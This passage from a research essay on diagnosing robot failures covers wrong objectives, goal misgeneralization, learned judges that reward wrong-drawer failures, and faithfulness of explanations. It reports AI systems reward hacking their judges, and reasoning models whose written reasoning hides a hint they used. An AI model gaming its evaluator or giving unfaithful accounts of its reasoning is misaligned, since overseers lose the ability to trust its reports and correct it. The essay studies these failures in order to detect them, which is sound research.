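P(wrong objective | glass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.27 / 0.375 = 0.72.

The wrong objective started as the less likely explanation and is now the more likely one. If the person asks again and gets the glass again, each likelihood is squared:

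(0.3 × 0.9²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.94.

This second step assumes that the trials are independent, so that one execution error doesn't make the next more likely. That would be reasonable if a brief reflection had caused the error, but not if the robot's camera is miscalibrated. Suppose the camera places everything 10 cm too far to the left, and a glass stands 10 cm to the left of the mug. The robot will reach for the mug and grip the glass instead, and it will keep doing so until somebody moves one of them.

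If a repeat also has a probability of 0.9 under this explanation, the second glass favors neither explanation, and the probability of a wrong objective stays at 0.72, as it would after ten more identical trials.

Some research on language models also links consistent mistakes to a wrong objective. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides models' errors into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. It describes failures dominated by bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. But many of its tests were exam questions, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer about physics may not know the right one. The paper later divides bias into a gap between the model's behavior and its training objective and a gap between that objective and the intended one. The miscalibrated camera would be an example of the first gap.

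### Trials that tell them apart

A better trial is one where the two explanations predict different results. The person could put the mug in plain view at one end of the counter and the glass at the other. A robot with the wrong objective will go to the glass. A robot with the miscalibrated camera will reach 10 cm to the left of the mug and close its gripper on air. Suppose the probability of going to the glass is 0.9 if the objective is wrong and 0.05 if the camera is miscalibrated. The probability of a wrong objective then rises from 0.72 to 0.98 if the robot goes to the glass, and falls to 0.21 if it doesn't.

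Placing the objects in plain view doesn't expose every perception fault. A robot whose software swaps the labels for mugs and glasses would still go to the glass when asked for the mug. Asking it for the glass would reveal the mistake, because it would bring the mug.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene the same and changed only the object named in the instruction. The new object was always visible and within reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials. Two of them did the same on real robots in 80.8% and 94.2% of trials. They usually picked up the original object successfully, so execution errors don't explain the result.

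Simple classifiers could accurately identify the requested object from the policies' internal activations, so the instruction had reached the networks, but it rarely determined what the robot picked up. By the definition above, these robots had a wrong objective, and a person who only repeated the request more clearly would probably get the same object again.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how training can produce a wrong objective. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles as skillfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, so the agent had not been taught to distinguish them.

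The robot that filled the pot to the brim had similar training, because every demonstration it saw ended with a full pot. In the game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. A few demonstrations with different amounts of water might repair the robot's objective in the same way, although a game agent trained on many levels is weak evidence about a household robot.

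Some policies barely seem to have an objective. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that was supposed to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it made nearly the same movements as before. A robot with the goal of picking up the bottle would presumably have looked for it. This policy seems to have been repeating a memorized motion, so correcting its goal would achieve little.

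The explanations for the mug and the glass therefore predict the following:

| Trial | Robot is after the glass | Miscalibrated camera | Confused labels | Memorized motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the mug, with the two far apart | Goes to the glass | Reaches beside the mug | Goes to the glass | Reaches for the glass's old place |
| Ask for the glass, with both where they were | Brings the glass | Reaches beside the glass | Brings the mug | Brings the glass |
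| Ask for the mug, with the glass gone | Looks for the glass or stops | Reaches beside the mug | Looks for the glass or stops | Reaches for the glass's old place |

No single trial separates all four, but the first two together do.

Other tests check whether the robot went to the right object. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, counted a policy's intention as correct if the gripper came close to the requested object at any point. On average, one version of the VLA π₀ did this in 89.5% of simulated runs, but it grasped the object in only 66.7% and completed the task in 48.9%. Most of its failures look like execution errors, the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues found.

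The difference may arise because many of the scenes Fang and colleagues used contained only the objects needed for the task, so the robot had little else to reach for. When they added distracting objects and worded the instruction so that following it took common sense, the share of correct intentions fell to 55%. The measure is also generous, since it counts an intention as correct if the gripper merely passes near the right object.

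*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) adds a measure of whether the robot grasped any object. A robot that grasps well but ends up far from the requested object probably has the wrong objective or has misidentified something. A robot that stops within 5 cm of the right object without holding it probably has trouble gripping.

Testers can also remove the arm. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulation in which a vision-language model could move objects directly along a path it chose. The model did considerably better this way than with the arm, so many of its failures with the arm came from execution. A failure that remains without the arm must come from the objective, the plan or the model's understanding of the scene.

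A person at home could try something similar by carrying out the robot's plan by hand, but this can hide a planning error. The plan from the wrong-burner run doesn't specify a burner, so almost anyone following it would light the one under the pot without thinking and conclude that the plan was fine.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a person mistakes a wrong objective for an execution error, they may make the robot better at doing the wrong thing. *CriticHack* (2026) shows how this can happen in training. As robots practiced a simulated drawer task with a learned model scoring their attempts, both successes and wrong-object failures increased. When the scores came from the simulator's own record of task completion, only successes increased.

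Across five training runs with one of the learned models, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures, in which the robot acted competently but on the wrong object. These may be harder to catch, since Violette and colleagues found that people often miss failures when the robot moves smoothly. More generally, Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable one with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

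The opposite mistake leads a person to change a correct objective. Someone who decides that the robot with the miscalibrated camera prefers glasses might spend an afternoon demonstrating how to fetch mugs. The robot would still reach 10 cm too far left, and it might now bring a mug to guests who asked for a glass.

The more probable diagnosis isn't always the better one to act on. With a 0.72 probability that the objective is wrong, correcting it is better unless a needless correction would be more than about 2.6 times (0.72 ÷ 0.28) as bad as a needless camera repair. Since moving a mug takes a few seconds, running another trial first will often be better than immediately correcting the objective or repairing the camera.

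### When a robot learns the wrong lesson

Robots that learn from people face the reverse problem of deciding whether a person's action expresses a preference. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) give the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The controls are so difficult that the person's best attempt spills three quarters of the cup. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated any movement will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

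Their method compares a demonstration only with similar or simpler movements that the person could probably have made. Most of those would spill more than the demonstration did, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that a robot that overestimates its teacher's abilities can become certain of the wrong objective, whereas one that underestimates them will at worst learn nothing. In a study with ten students, the method recovered the intended objective more accurately than two alternatives. The researchers had deliberately made the controls difficult, so the results don't show how well the method would work with a skilled teacher.

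Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who correct a robot by pushing its arm. The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as the height of a cup above the table. A standard method updates the weights θ after each push:

θ′ = θ − α(Φ_H − Φ_R)

Φ_R holds the features of the path the robot had planned, Φ_H holds those of the path after the push, and α sets how fast the robot learns. The robot learns the wrong lesson when the person cares about something that isn't among the features. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their body, and the push also lowers it slightly. A robot that doesn't consider its distance from people will learn that this person likes cups to be carried close to the table.

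Bobu and colleagues had the robot first check whether the push made sense as a correction to a feature it knew. It works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares this with the actual push u:

β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act, such as seven for an arm with seven joints, and ‖u‖² measures the effort of the push. To use invented numbers, if a person pushes straight down with an effort of 10 when 9 would have been enough, β = 7/2 = 3.5. If they push sideways with an effort of 10 when a downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as far, β = 7/18 ≈ 0.39. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would not push so hard sideways. The robot uses β to estimate the probability that the correction was about something its objective already includes, and the lower that probability, the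 less it changes its weights.

The first study recorded 12 people correcting a robot arm, and β was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature they were correcting. A second 12-person study compared the new method with the standard one while the robot learned. When people corrected a feature the robot didn't know, the new method kept its behavior significantly closer to what they wanted (p = 0.001). When the robot knew the feature, the methods performed about equally well (p = 0.9991). People also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

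Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds, so the group wasn't typical of non-experts. The participants also saw the desired movement before they corrected the robot. The method only keeps the robot from learning something false. The robot doesn't learn that the person wanted more space, so it may come just as close the next time.

The method also can't recognize every fix for a slip. Suppose a worn motor lets the arm sag and someone lifts it straight back up. This is an efficient way to raise a cup, so β will be high, and the robot will learn that the person likes cups to be carried higher. To avoid this, it would have to detect that its arm was already below the planned path before anyone touched it.

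### When the instruction is unclear

Some failures are hard to classify even with full information. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, had Claude Opus 5 control simulated robots by writing code, then read the records of 413 failed attempts and gave each a single cause:

| Cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The instruction didn't state the criterion for success | 79 |
| The criterion contradicted the instruction | 19 |
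| Time or steps ran out while the model dealt with undocumented behavior of the machine | 140 |
| The object or the force needed was beyond the robot's limits | 75 |
| The model made an error in perception, control or waiting | 100 |

In 14 of the first 79 attempts, the robot had to open a drawer. It pulled the drawer out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped before reaching a bottle that stood in the way. The scoring program required more than 140 mm.

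The robot stopped where it meant to, so this wasn't an execution error. It would have been one if the robot had aimed for 150 mm and the drawer had jammed at 136 mm, even though the final position would have been the same. It also wasn't a planning error by the robot's own standard, although a robot that knew it had to pass 140 mm should have planned to move the bottle first.

By the definition above, it was a wrong objective, provided that the 140 mm threshold represents what a person would want. The robot counted 62 mm as open, but the scoring program didn't. The robot took its objective from an instruction that gave no distance, so the meaning of "open" matters. *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) distinguishes words such as "tall", whose standard depends on context, from words such as "empty", whose standard doesn't.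 "Open" usually seems to require only some opening, since a half-open door is open, and on that reading the robot followed its instruction.

Demonstrations would have given the robot a better guide to what the designers expected. In the 50 that Chu and colleagues replayed, the drawer ended at a median of 156 mm out of a possible 160. But the lowest was 127 mm, so even the demonstrators didn't always pass the threshold.

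"Unclear instruction" is the most useful diagnosis because it leads to the easiest repair. The person can say "open it all the way" without retraining the robot or adjusting its gripper. If the robot then opens the drawer fully, the instruction was the problem. If it keeps stopping short with nothing in the way, the fault is in the robot. Jiang and colleagues saw similar behavior in the policies they tested, which kept going for the original object. At home, opening the drawer 62 mm may not be a failure, since that could be enough for someone who only wants a spoon.

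The success criterion can also be wrong. In nine attempts, the instruction was to put the left moka pot on the stove, but the scoring program checked the other pot. In one of these, the robot placed the left pot 1.2 mm from the center of the burner and was still scored as a failure. Its objective matched the instruction, so any attempt to repair the robot would have made it worse.

Some perception errors look just like a wrong objective. A robot asked to put alphabet soup and cream cheese in a basket put in the cream cheese and a can of tomatoes, then reported that it was done. It had never inspected the soup, which was behind a milk carton. Someone who saw only the basket might conclude that the robot had the wrong item on its list. Moving the soup into view and asking again would be a good test, because a robot that had merely overlooked the soup should now pick it up.

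Chu and colleagues assigned the causes by reading the records, and could not determine the cause in five cases where a bottle had to go in a drawer. The proportions also depend heavily on the tasks tested. Missing or contradictory criteria account for 59 of 104 failures in one set of tasks, but only 38 of 302 in another. The proportions therefore don't show how often household robots would misunderstand what people want.

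## Whether failure explanations can reveal a wrong objective

The robot that fills the pot to the brim would probably never produce a failure explanation. There is a short argument for this, and it applies to any robot that achieves a wrong objective:

1. An explainer starts only after something detects a failure.
2. Detecting a failure means comparing the outcome with the objective that the robot received or learned.
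3. A robot that achieves a wrong objective passes this comparison.
4. So the explainer has nothing to explain.

The last two steps follow from the first two, so the argument depends on whether real explainers work as the first two describe.

### Who or what starts the explainer

The first premise is true of explainers that wait for an error. The robot that Das and colleagues simulated explains a failure after an action returns −1, but every action succeeds in the run where the pot is filled to the top. The proactive explanations that LeMasurier and colleagues tested start earlier, when one of the task's assumptions turns out to be false, but filling the pot to the top doesn't violate any of those assumptions.

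Other programs can give explanations before a failure. RONAR narrates while the robot works, and Hayes and Shah's program answers questions about a policy at any time. Someone who heard "I am filling the pot to the top" could object before the robot reached the stove, but they would have to be listening and notice that an ordinary step was wrong.

The person can also report the failure. People who see a robot fail seem to want to know what it was trying to do. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), online participants watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was slightly out of its reach. They wanted to know why it had failed. If it only shook its head, they also wanted to know why it had disobeyed, and if it kept moving its arm, they also wanted to know what it intended. But this failure was obvious, because the robot never got hold of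 the cup. People can't report a smoother failure if they miss it, as many did in the study by Violette and colleagues.

A person's report that a run failed may not be enough if the explainer still applies the same standard. Suppose the person tells REFLECT that the boil-water run failed. The brimming pot meets REFLECT's written condition for success, so the LLM would have to answer that nothing went wrong or blame a step that was fine.

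### Which objective the detector uses

The second premise is false for many current detectors. AHA and Guardian compare a robot's pictures with the instruction, not with whatever the policy learned to pursue. A learned policy may not have an explicit objective to compare them with anyway. A separate judge that holds the original instruction can therefore catch a robot that pursues something else, but only if the instruction covers what the person wants. A perfect judge would reach these verdicts:

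| What the judge compares the outcome with | Asked for the mug, the robot brings the glass it was after | Asked to "boil some water", the robot fills the pot to the brim |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's learned objective | Success | Success |
| The instruction | Failure | Success |
| What the person wants | Failure | Failure |

Lists of failure types cover the mug and the glass better than the pot. FailGen's list, for example, includes a wrong target object but not a wrong aim. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) define a broader type, the semantic misalignment failure, in which the robot does something meaningful that doesn't match its instruction. They describe detecting these failures as underexplored, and they built training examples from existing recordings of robots following instructions.

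A report that a robot acted on the wrong object can be correct without revealing the robot's objective. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) attributes some of the wrong targets that VLAs reach for to perception errors in scenes with several objects. The label "wrong object" is still useful because it gives the person a reason to run another trial.

### Learned judges and the wrong drawer

A judge that is given the instruction must also apply it correctly. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM on more than a million recordings to estimate from a video how far a task has progressed and whether it has succeeded. They also paired videos with instructions for other tasks and trained the model to score these pairs as showing no progress, so that its scores would depend on the instruction.

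Liang and colleagues highlight what they call semantic failures, in which a robot moves smoothly and plausibly but violates its instruction. The robot grasps the wrong object in one example and puts a cup down instead of pouring from it in the other. Robometer's progress estimates stayed low in both, so it could flag the failures even though nothing had dropped or stalled. But these are only two examples. When the team measured failure detection on 100 runs, the 70 failures were either irreversible mistakes, such as drops and spills, or runs that made too little progress.

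More evidence comes from a robot that practiced putting a bowl on a cluttered table. RoboReward, another learned judge, gave 45 false verdicts of success, while Robometer gave none. RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot handled something other than the bowl.

*CriticHack* found a case where Robometer does much worse. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. In one set of runs, Robometer's test for success accepted 73% of the runs in which the robot opened the correct drawer and 89% of those in which it opened the wrong one. An explainer that relied on this test would have produced no explanation for most of the wrong-drawer failures.

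Changing the instruction to name the upper drawer made little difference, and Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one. It seems to have identified that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. Robometer probably did much better with the bowl because a bowl looks different from the other things on a table, whereas two drawers may differ only in their position.

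An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but in most failures the robot made little progress, which made them easy to score correctly. Successes scored higher than wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The same mistake gave robots a wrong objective when they practiced this task with Robometer scoring their attempts. The table compares this training with training on the simulator's own record, and includes trials of the resulting policies on a real robot:

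| Training | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| On Robometer's scores | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| On the simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Before rounding, training on Robometer's scores produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-drawer failures in simulation than training on the true record, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13 points. The success rate also rose, so an engineer who checked only that would have concluded that the training was working.

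A formula shows why both rose. Training of this kind favors runs with high scores but penalizes the policy for moving far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, a run τ that had probability π₀(τ) before training ends up with a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β},

where r(τ) is the run's score, and a smaller β lets training change the policy more. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18.

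To simplify, suppose every run gets the average score for its group and β is 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of runs, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures can rise even if Robometer scores successes higher, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above the average run.

Engineers can therefore look for the problem before training by running the original policy, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether wrong-object failures score higher than the runs they could replace. This check gave the right prediction in all nine training studies in *CriticHack*, although two of the predictions came after the training. The researchers also found a remedy for simulated training. After each run, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then scored new pictures of the scene. A robot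 that had opened the wrong drawer no longer got credit for it, and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points.

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) offer a way to sort the errors of such judges. They trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks using only a judge's scores, then compared perceived success (the most progress the judge reported) with true success. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the robot has learned to earn high scores without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. If both are low, the judge has usually detected the failure, but its scores are too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

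A judge that gives weak signals can still label an attempt a failure and trigger an explanation. But if the robot has learned to exploit the judge, which is called reward hacking, the failure is labeled a success and no explanation follows. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, general models from 2025, failed as judges mostly through reward hacking. SOLE-R1, a judge that Schroeder and colleagues trained to reason about progress in videos, more often failed by giving weak signals. Robots guided by SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 for GPT-5.

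These results limit the objection that a separate judge can hold the instruction. A judge that also trained the robot isn't separate, because the robot learned its objective from that judge's scores. Comparing the outcome with those scores then amounts to comparing it with the robot's own objective. In that case the second premise is true, and the explainer inherits the robot's wrong objective.

### Ways to expose the objective

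An explanation could avoid this problem by showing the person what the robot is after and letting them judge it. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, do this with counterfactual scenes, which differ from the real one in some detail. In their example, a robot has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs, and it crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner might blame the coffee table it ran into. Their method has five steps:

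1. The person says that the robot failed.
2. The person demonstrates the task once.
3. A program looks for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as the person did.
4. The person sees the robot succeed in the changed scene, for instance with a ceramic mug, and says whether the changed feature should matter.
5. If it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration in which that feature varies, and trains the robot on them.

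For the third step, the program has a list of features, such as the color and shape of each object. It changes as few of them as it can while keeping |aₜ − aₜʰ| < ε at every time t. Here aₜ is the action the robot would take in the changed scene, aₜʰ is the action the person took, and ε is the limit on the difference between them.

The fourth step makes this relevant to a wrong objective. Someone who wants any mug will answer that the material shouldn't matter, while someone who considers the glass object a cup rather than a mug will answer that it should. The answer depends on what the person wants, so the program can't work it out from the robot's behavior.

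Peng and colleagues tested the method on 20 people, only 10% of whom had worked with machine learning. Each person saw failures in 12 simulated tasks, which involved moving to a colored goal, unlocking a door or placing objects with a robot arm. They named the feature they thought had caused each failure, then answered again after seeing a counterfactual. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three kinds of task (p < 0.001). In an earlier pilot without counterfactuals, none of five people did better than chance at picking out the features that mattered.

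People could also relate the counterfactual to a goal. For example, when the task was to reach a blue object and the counterfactual showed the robot reaching a red one, they correctly rejected the change 79% of the time. More accurate answers led to better retraining.

Practice may explain part of the improvement in accuracy, because everyone answered first without the counterfactual and then with it. The researchers also supplied the demonstrations and told people which goal to adopt. At home, a person would have to provide both, and the method would need a list of features that happened to include the right one.

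With such a list, the method might work well for the brimming pot. Suppose the person demonstrates how to draw two cups of water. The program might find that the robot would have done the same with a pot that holds exactly two cups. This would show the person that the robot fills every pot to the top, and they could reply that pot size shouldn't matter. But the process starts only when the person reports a failure, so it wouldn't help someone who hadn't noticed the extra water.

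Another approach is to break the objective into parts. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that measures by how much a simulated robot met or missed each written requirement. If a requirement has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x describes the state of the robot and its surroundings, then f(x) is the score. For "at most two cups of water", f(x) would be 2 minus the number of cups. A pot with eight cups would score −6, even if the robot had met every other requirement. When several requirements must hold together, their combined score is the lowest individual score. If a requirement must hold for a whole second, its score is the lowest value during that second.

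A success rate can hide problems in how a robot completes a task. Two policies almost always succeeded at turning on a stove and putting a pot on it. But in 42 of one policy's 49 successes and 47 of the other's 50, the robot pushed the stove button with a force above 140 newtons, a limit based on a safety standard. The benchmark counted these runs as successes because it had no force requirement.

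The tool can also expose a success criterion that is too strict. In a task with two mugs and two plates, one policy failed 5 of 50 runs, each by less than 4 mm, even though both mugs were on their plates every time. An explainer that started from the benchmark's results would have had to explain five failures that most people would call successes.

But the scores don't identify the objective. In one run, the robot put a juice carton in a basket when it should have put in a chocolate pudding, and scored −448.5 mm. That number reflects where the pudding was, so a robot that had done nothing might have scored about the same. The tool also works only in simulation, and somebody has to write each requirement. Anyone who thought to write "at most two cups" could have put it in the instruction. For a non-expert, the list of requirements may be more useful than the scores, because someone who reads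 "the pot is full" can object to it without measurements.

A robot can also show its objective through movement. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, did this for tasks in which something blocks the arm, such as a cup that is too heavy to lift. The gripper stays on the cup while the elbow rises, which makes it look as if the robot is straining to lift it. The program chooses a smooth movement that keeps the sum

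Σ_b d(m_b, x_d − x_f)

low, where x_f is the place where the gripper got stuck and x_d is where it should have gone. The movement of body part b, such as the elbow or shoulder, is m_b. The value of d is lower when m_b is large and points the same way as the movement that the gripper couldn't make.

They showed 120 people online either these movements or a robot that simply repeated its failed attempt. Of those who saw the new movements, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of the others. They also gave the correct cause a better average rank, 1.98 out of five compared with 3.02. If somebody had wanted the robot to slide the cup aside, the rising elbow would reveal the misunderstanding. But the study did not test this, because the robot had the right objective in every task. The method also needs a failed attempt to act out, so it can't be used when a robot successfully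 lifts a cup its owner wanted it to slide.

### Whether people can tell the two faults apart

No published study appears to have tested directly whether explanations help non-experts tell a wrong objective from an execution error. In the closest studies, participants never had to choose between the two. Das and colleagues simulated 30 failures by combining objects with causes, and the robot's objective was correct in all of them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the fault is always in the objective. A robot arm names features that its learned reward doesn't specify well enough, and people then give three demonstrations for each task. The main measure is how closely a reward learned from those demonstrations matches the intended one.

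It is also unclear how to measure whether someone has understood a robot's objective. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found preliminary attempts in some earlier studies, but no comprehensive method.

A direct test could show all participants the same video of a robot that brings the glass when somebody asks for the mug. The robot would have a wrong objective for half of the participants and a miscalibrated camera for the other half. Some participants would get an explanation that stated the robot's objective, and all of them would choose a repair that the researchers could then try. The test should also include runs like the brimming pot, without any warning, to find out whether people notice a failure that no detector has reported.

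The program that generates the explanation would have to get the objective from somewhere other than the instruction. If it used the instruction, it would report "I was trying to bring the mug" in both cases. That report would be true of the robot with the miscalibrated camera and false of the other, and the person would have no way to tell which robot they had.

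## Plausible explanations that are false

If a robot brings a glass instead of a mug, the explanation "I was trying to bring the mug" is convincing whether or not it is true. It answers the person's question and matches what they already assumed, regardless of what made the robot reach for the glass.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes a faithful explanation from one that gives a sound argument for the task. People often confuse the two, but a sound argument may have nothing to do with how the model decided.

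An explanation of a robot's behavior is correct if everything in it other than the robot's reasons is true, including which event caused which. It is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones the robot acted on. Invented kitchen examples show how an explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

An explanation can be plausible but false. Suppose a robot drops a pot and reports that the handle was wet. A person who has just watched the robot at the sink believes the report, but the handle was dry, and the pot slipped because one of the robot's finger pads was worn.

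An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a robot brings a glass instead of a mug and explains that the mug looked dirty. A person might have that reason, but the robot's policy was repeating a memorized motion, like the one in *LIBERO-PRO* that closed the gripper even though the bottle was absent. "I reached for where the glass usually stands" would be faithful, but many listeners would find it odd.

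An explanation can be faithful without being correct, and vice versa. A robot that mistakes a colander for the pot may explain that it put the pot on the stove because somebody wanted boiled water. That is its real reason, but the pot isn't on the stove. Another robot turns off the burner and explains that the water was boiling. This is true, and a good reason to turn off a burner, but the robot's policy turns it off after eight minutes whether or not the water is boiling. Nobody would notice until the pot was fuller than usual and the water was still lukewarm after eight minutes. A person who remembered the explanation would then suspect that the robot couldn't recognize boiling water, and might clean its camera.

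Most accuracy figures for systems such as REFLECT and AHA measure correctness, because people or programs compared each explanation with the known cause of the failure. Satisfaction ratings are closer to measuring plausibility. Neither type of measure tests whether the reasons stated in an explanation actually determined what the robot did.

The design of many explainers gives little reason to assume that their explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that when a separate component learns to write explanations from human-written examples, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. The network that Das and colleagues trained has this design, and so does a VLM that watches somebody else's robot. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome where faithfulness has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations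 with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as a goal of the explainer rather than a merit of the explanation, and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. A company that tunes its robot's explanations to raise user ratings is selecting for plausibility, and the ratings will rise whether or not the explanations become more accurate.

### An invented event, a wrong cause, an invented reason

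False explanations of a failure go wrong in different places, and each calls for a different check.

| What is false | Explanation | What happened | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event | "The pot hit the tap, and I lost my grip" | The pot touched nothing | The log, which records no contact |
| The cause | "I was moving fast, so the pot slipped" | The arm was moving fast, but a worn pad let the handle slide and would have done so at any speed | Carrying the pot slowly, and seeing it slip again |
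| The robot's reason | "I filled the pot to the top so that it wouldn't boil dry" | Every demonstration the robot learned from ended with a full pot | Asking for water that will boil for only a minute, and getting a full pot again |

An invented event is the easiest error to catch, at least for someone who can read the log. Non-experts often miss invented details when they have only the explanation. Even the log may not show whether the event happened, since a robot without a touch sensor on its wrist would have no record of a collision there.

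An explanation that names the wrong cause still passes that check. The arm was moving fast, as the log shows, but someone has to try or simulate a lower speed to find out whether that caused the failure. The models Dan tested had accurate measurements throughout but named the right fault in fewer than half of the cases.

An invented reason is even harder to check, because it concerns the policy's internal workings. The full pot, the camera images and the motor readings fit the invented reason, "so that it wouldn't boil dry", just as well as the real one, "because the pots were always full". A person who believes the invented reason will tell the robot not to worry about boiling dry, and the robot will keep filling the pot.

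### Reasons made up afterwards

People invent reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none of them gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by working out a sensible reason for it, much as an onlooker would, and mistake that reason for a memory of how they decided.

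This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of events or reasons that the speaker has no evidence for. The shoppers couldn't tell what had influenced them and gave a reasonable explanation instead, but they weren't lying.

Ehsan and colleagues turned this into an engineering method in *Rationalization* (2018). They recorded people thinking aloud while playing Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and trained a neural network to translate the state of the game and the frog's move into the kind of remark a player would make. A separate program, which had learned the game by trial and error, chose the moves, and the network had no access to that program's reasons. If the frog waited at the curb, the network might produce a remark about waiting for a gap in the traffic, because people say that when they wait.

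Ehsan and colleagues defined a rationalization as an explanation of the program's behavior as if a human had done it, and did not claim that it revealed how the program made its decisions. People were more satisfied with rationalizations than with plain statements of the move or the program's own numbers. A satisfying explanation may be enough for someone who is only keeping a robot company, but someone trying to repair it needs to know whether it waits for gaps in the traffic or has learned to pause at curbs, because only the second would make it pause at an empty road.

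Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so the text can't be an excuse made up afterwards in the ordinary sense, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored a particular answer. A model that switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning argued for the hinted answer on other grounds.

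A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so these questions required little written reasoning. On harder problems the text may matter more. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, cite Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a model can't solve a problem without written reasoning, the steps have to appear in the text. In their experiment, forcing a wrong step into the text changed the final answer to match. Moving a robot arm may be more like following a hint, because many VLAs do it without writing any text.

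### Whether a robot's written reasoning moves it

Some VLAs generate a few sentences before each burst of movement, with details such as the stove's location and the need to turn its knob. If those sentences determine the movement, they are a record of why the robot moved as it did, and an explainer could pass them on.

The direct test is to keep the camera image the same, replace the sentences, and see whether the robot moves differently. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state it formally. In a simplified version, let o be what the robot observes, z the reasoning it writes and a its action. Researchers then look at

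P(a | o, do(z = z′)),

where "do" means that they write z′ in themselves instead of waiting for the policy to produce it. If the action stays the same whatever z′ is, the reasoning has no effect on it. In a completely faithful policy, o influences a only through z. If researchers overwrite "keep to the lane" with "turn right", a car driven by such a policy turns right, and nothing in the camera image pulls it back.

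Agreement between a policy's reasoning and its action is weaker evidence that the reasoning produced the action. Foutter and colleagues show that a faithful policy's reasoning must fit the scene and the movement, but that a policy can pass every check for this fit and still compute its movements some other way. Guardian's consistency with its own analysis is limited evidence for the same reason.

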